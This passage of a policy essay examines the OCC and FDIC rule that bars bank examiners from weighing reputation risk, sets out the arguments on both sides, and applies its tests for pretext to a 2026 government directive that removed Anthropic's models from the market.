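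Precautions also need a review date, because public fear usually fades before the rules it prompted are removed. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions was easier to justify because the company reviewed it within months and removed most of the false positives. If nobody completes a review, the default should depend on whether it would be worse to drop a needed precaution or to keep an unneeded one. A filter against rude words can lapse, but a safeguard against biological weapons should stay until someone shows that a narrower one works. Someone senior should have to approve each extension.

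### Reputation risk at the banks

American bank regulators have recently tried a blunter safeguard by forbidding their staff to consider reputation at all. In 1995 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made reputation one of nine categories of risk. Examiners could then criticise a bank for serving a lawful business that might make the bank unpopular.

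In *Regulating Bank Reputation Risk*, the legal scholar Hill argues that considering reputation risk usually added little, because regulators already had strong tools for the underlying problems, and that it sometimes let them take sides in disputes about guns, payday lending and fossil fuels. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, went further in an April statement (OCC, 2026), saying that regulators and banks had too often used reputation risk as a "pretext" for decisions unrelated to a bank's safety.

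The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, stopped examining banks for reputation risk in 2025. Their final rule (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 9 June 2026, bars their staff from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk, or encouraging it to drop a customer for that reason. The agencies argue that examiners can't predict what will anger the public, and that trying diverts effort from risks they can measure. They also argue that a bank that turns away profitable customers to satisfy an examiner may end up less safe.

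The agencies' best evidence against reputation ratings is that the OCC's did not help predict which banks would fail, once its analysts had accounted for the banks' general ratings. Reputation warnings may have prevented some failures by leading banks to change course, but warnings about financial risk can do the same, and the financial risk ratings still helped predict failures. The finding therefore counts against reputation ratings, although a scandal can do a lot of damage without destroying a bank. The evidence of abuse is weaker. When commenters objected that the agencies hadn't shown that reputation risk caused banks to drop customers, the agencies replied that the potential for misuse was reason enough.

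Defenders of reputation risk point out that banks depend on confidence. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and it failed. The agencies answer that those depositors were worried about the bank's finances. They add that the rule still lets examiners consider fears about a bank's financial or operational condition. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule look better by moving the strongest counterexample into another category. In American Banker's *Reputational risk rule shows why subjectivity is so hard to ban*, Todd Baker of Columbia University calls drawing a hard line between these categories "a fool's errand", because a scandal may reveal that a bank's managers are incompetent.

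Erickson, in *Eliminating reputational risk oversight was a regulatory mistake*, similarly argues for keeping reputation risk as an early warning. He says trust erodes slowly, often without metrics to track it. But examiners who can't measure the erosion will find it hard to show that their warnings are more than personal opinions.

The ban may also be easy to evade. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told American Banker that an examiner who dislikes a bank's cryptocurrency client could describe the same objection as operational risk. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution would rather publish the ratings examiners give banks, so outsiders can judge the examiners. That would expose inconsistent treatment, but publishing a bad rating could start a run on the bank.

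*OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) points out that the rule doesn't stop banks from considering their own reputations. Restricting examiners but not banks is sensible, because a bank that loses customers over an unpopular client bears a real reaction cost, and an examiner's warning about the client can itself help to create that cost.

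In practice the division is less clear. In October 2026 the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to turn customers away because of their beliefs or lawful business. The OCC blamed broad reputation policies without clear standards (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Gould called the report "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated, but the OCC had reported only that their policies may have led them to do so. The OCC had told examiners not to push banks away from unpopular customers, and it is now pressing banks to keep them.

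The Federal Reserve, which also supervises banks, removed reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025. It proposed a formal rule without dissent in February 2026, but its 2026 voting record listed no final version by late October.

For AI, the most useful part of the OCC and FDIC rule may be its list of signs of pretext. The agencies will look for poorly supported justifications, unexplained differences in how they treat similar parties, and actions that cut someone off completely. The vague June 2026 directive that took Anthropic's models off the market but left a similar OpenAI model alone had all three. Officials in a real emergency might also act quickly, explain little and stop everything, so these signs don't prove bad faith. But under a comparable rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it treated the two companies differently, and Anthropic could have asked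 a court to judge the explanation.
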